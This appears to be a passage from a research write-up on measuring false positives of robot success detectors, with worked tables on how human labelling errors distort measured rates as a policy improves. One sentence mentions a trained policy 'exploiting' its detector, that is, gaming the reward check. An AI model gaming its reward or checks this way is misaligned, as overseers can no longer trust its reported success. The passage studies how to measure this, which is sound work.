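Measured error rates for human annotators are hard to find. In Song and colleagues' audit, two annotators independently looked at pictures of all 61 defects, and both judged the rule's verdict wrong every time. But the audit had kept only cases that were clear from the pictures, and borderline attempts would surely cause more disagreement. A laboratory can measure this disagreement by having two people separately label the same hundred rollouts.

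People can also share a detector's blind spot if they watch the same video. The person judging a cube in a tray should have a camera view that shows whether the cube touches the floor, even if the detector lacks that view. It also makes sense to hide the detector's verdict and the policy's training reward from the labeller. Navasardyan and colleagues note that RoboArena's human comparisons are similarly double-blind.

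On a physical robot, an instrument can sometimes measure the outcome directly. A position sensor on each drawer would settle the drawer task, for example. The sensors already in the robot's arms are less reliable for this. Bedi trained one classifier on joint velocities and another on simple features of the final camera image, and measured how many of the false successes each could find:

| Task | Joint velocities | Camera image |
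|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

Adding force readings to the joint data made no measurable difference. The joint results are optimistic because the simulator had no sensor noise. Some of the differences the classifier relied on were as small as one part in a thousand, and Bedi expects that a real robot's noise would hide them.

### Small label errors matter more as the policy improves

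Suppose a detector accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures, and a person labeling 10,000 rollouts mislabels 2% of successes and 2% of failures. The person's errors are unrelated to the detector's.

| | Policy succeeds 20% of the time | Policy succeeds 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures labelled as failures | 7,840 | 294 |
| Successes labelled as failures | 40 | 194 |
| Measured false-positive rate | 20.4% | 49.8% |
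| True false-positive rate | 20% | 20% |

For the better policy, 40% of the labelled failures are really successes, and the detector correctly accepts most of them, so the measured false-positive rate more than doubles even though neither the detector nor the kind of failure has changed. A laboratory could easily mistake this rise for coverage shift or exploitation. A control group trained on ground truth would show a similar rise if its policy improved as much, but comparing groups with different success rates would give a biased result.

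Most of this error is removed if a second person checks every rollout that the first labelled as a failure. For the better policy, that means checking 488 more videos. If the second person also makes errors 2% of the time, independently of the first, the measured rate falls to 21%. The improvement will be smaller if both people find the same videos ambiguous, and those rollouts need another camera angle or an instrument.
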